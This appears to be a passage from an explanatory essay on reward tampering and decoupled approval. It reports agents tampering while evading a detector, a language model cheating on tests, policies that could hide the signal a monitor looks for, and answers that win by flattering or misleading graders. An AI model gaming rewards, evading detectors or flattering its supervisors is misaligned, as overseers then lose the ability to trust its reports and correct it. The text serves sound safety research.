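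The detector penalised tampering and ended the episode if it was confident that tampering had occurred. The agent learned to move the two blocks alternately, a little at a time, and tampered without triggering the detector in 46% of episodes. Decoupled approval does not depend on recognising tampering, so the agent gains nothing from this kind of evasion. But the supervisor in these tests was accurate and easy to query, and training took about 100 million steps, far more than a person could rate.

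Decoupling goes back to the 2017 paper by Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues that proved the no-free-lunch theorem for corrupt rewards. The theorem applies when an agent can learn a state's reward only by visiting that state, so the only evidence about a corrupt state comes from the state itself. Everitt and colleagues also showed that an agent can do better if it can learn about a state's reward from other states too. If at most q states provide false information, the majority of 2q + 1 reports from different states must be right. Decoupled approval uses a weaker form of this separation. The supervisor rates an action other than the one the agent takes, but in the same situation, so the agent still learns about the situations it meets. The method works even if tampering changes the ratings, as long as it affects all queries alike.

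Later work on language models has mostly tried to stop tampering in other ways, and the remedies Gupta and Joshi list do not include decoupled approval. In the Phi-4-mini experiment, researchers found a pattern in the model's internal activity that accompanied shortcuts, then gave less credit to attempts that showed it strongly. This cut cheating from 99.9% to 24.9% of attempts and raised the share of problems solved from 1.2% to 12.0%. Like the detector in REALab, the method has to recognise cheating, so a policy might learn to cheat without showing the pattern. For a coding agent, running the tests in a fresh environment the agent has never touched could provide much of the independence that decoupling aims for.

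### Why decoupling doesn't stop misleading answers

Decoupling removes errors caused by the executed action, but not errors caused by the query itself. Suppose the supervisor overrates query k by an amount b that depends on the content of k. The average update then includes the average of b∇ log π(k | s), which is the gradient of the bias and doesn't vanish because b and k are not independent. For example, if the supervisor reads a persuasive answer as a query, that answer still scores 68%, compared with 56% for a careful one, whichever answer the agent sends.

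Everitt and colleagues' majority rule has the same limit. It works when a corrupt state can't corrupt the reports from other states, but a misleading answer may fool every grader that reads it. Each grader the developer adds then produces another false report, so the majority can be wrong no matter how many graders there are.

Uesato and colleagues call an action self-aggrandizing if taking it raises the ratings of queries about that same action. In the earlier example, suppose tampering adds 10 only to the ratings of queries about tampering. If the agent tampers with probability t, those ratings average 10t, while ratings of queries about work average 1. Training therefore favours work when t is below 10% and tampering when t is above it. Uesato and colleagues suspect that decoupled approval could still be safe when self-aggrandizing actions are rare enough, but they have not proved it.

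Flattery can have two effects on a person who gives feedback over many months. It can make them more generous to every reply, in which case decoupling removes the advantage of flattery, because unsent replies gain as much as sent ones. It can also teach them to prefer flattering replies. Unsent replies that contain flattery will then score higher too, and decoupled training will reinforce flattery.
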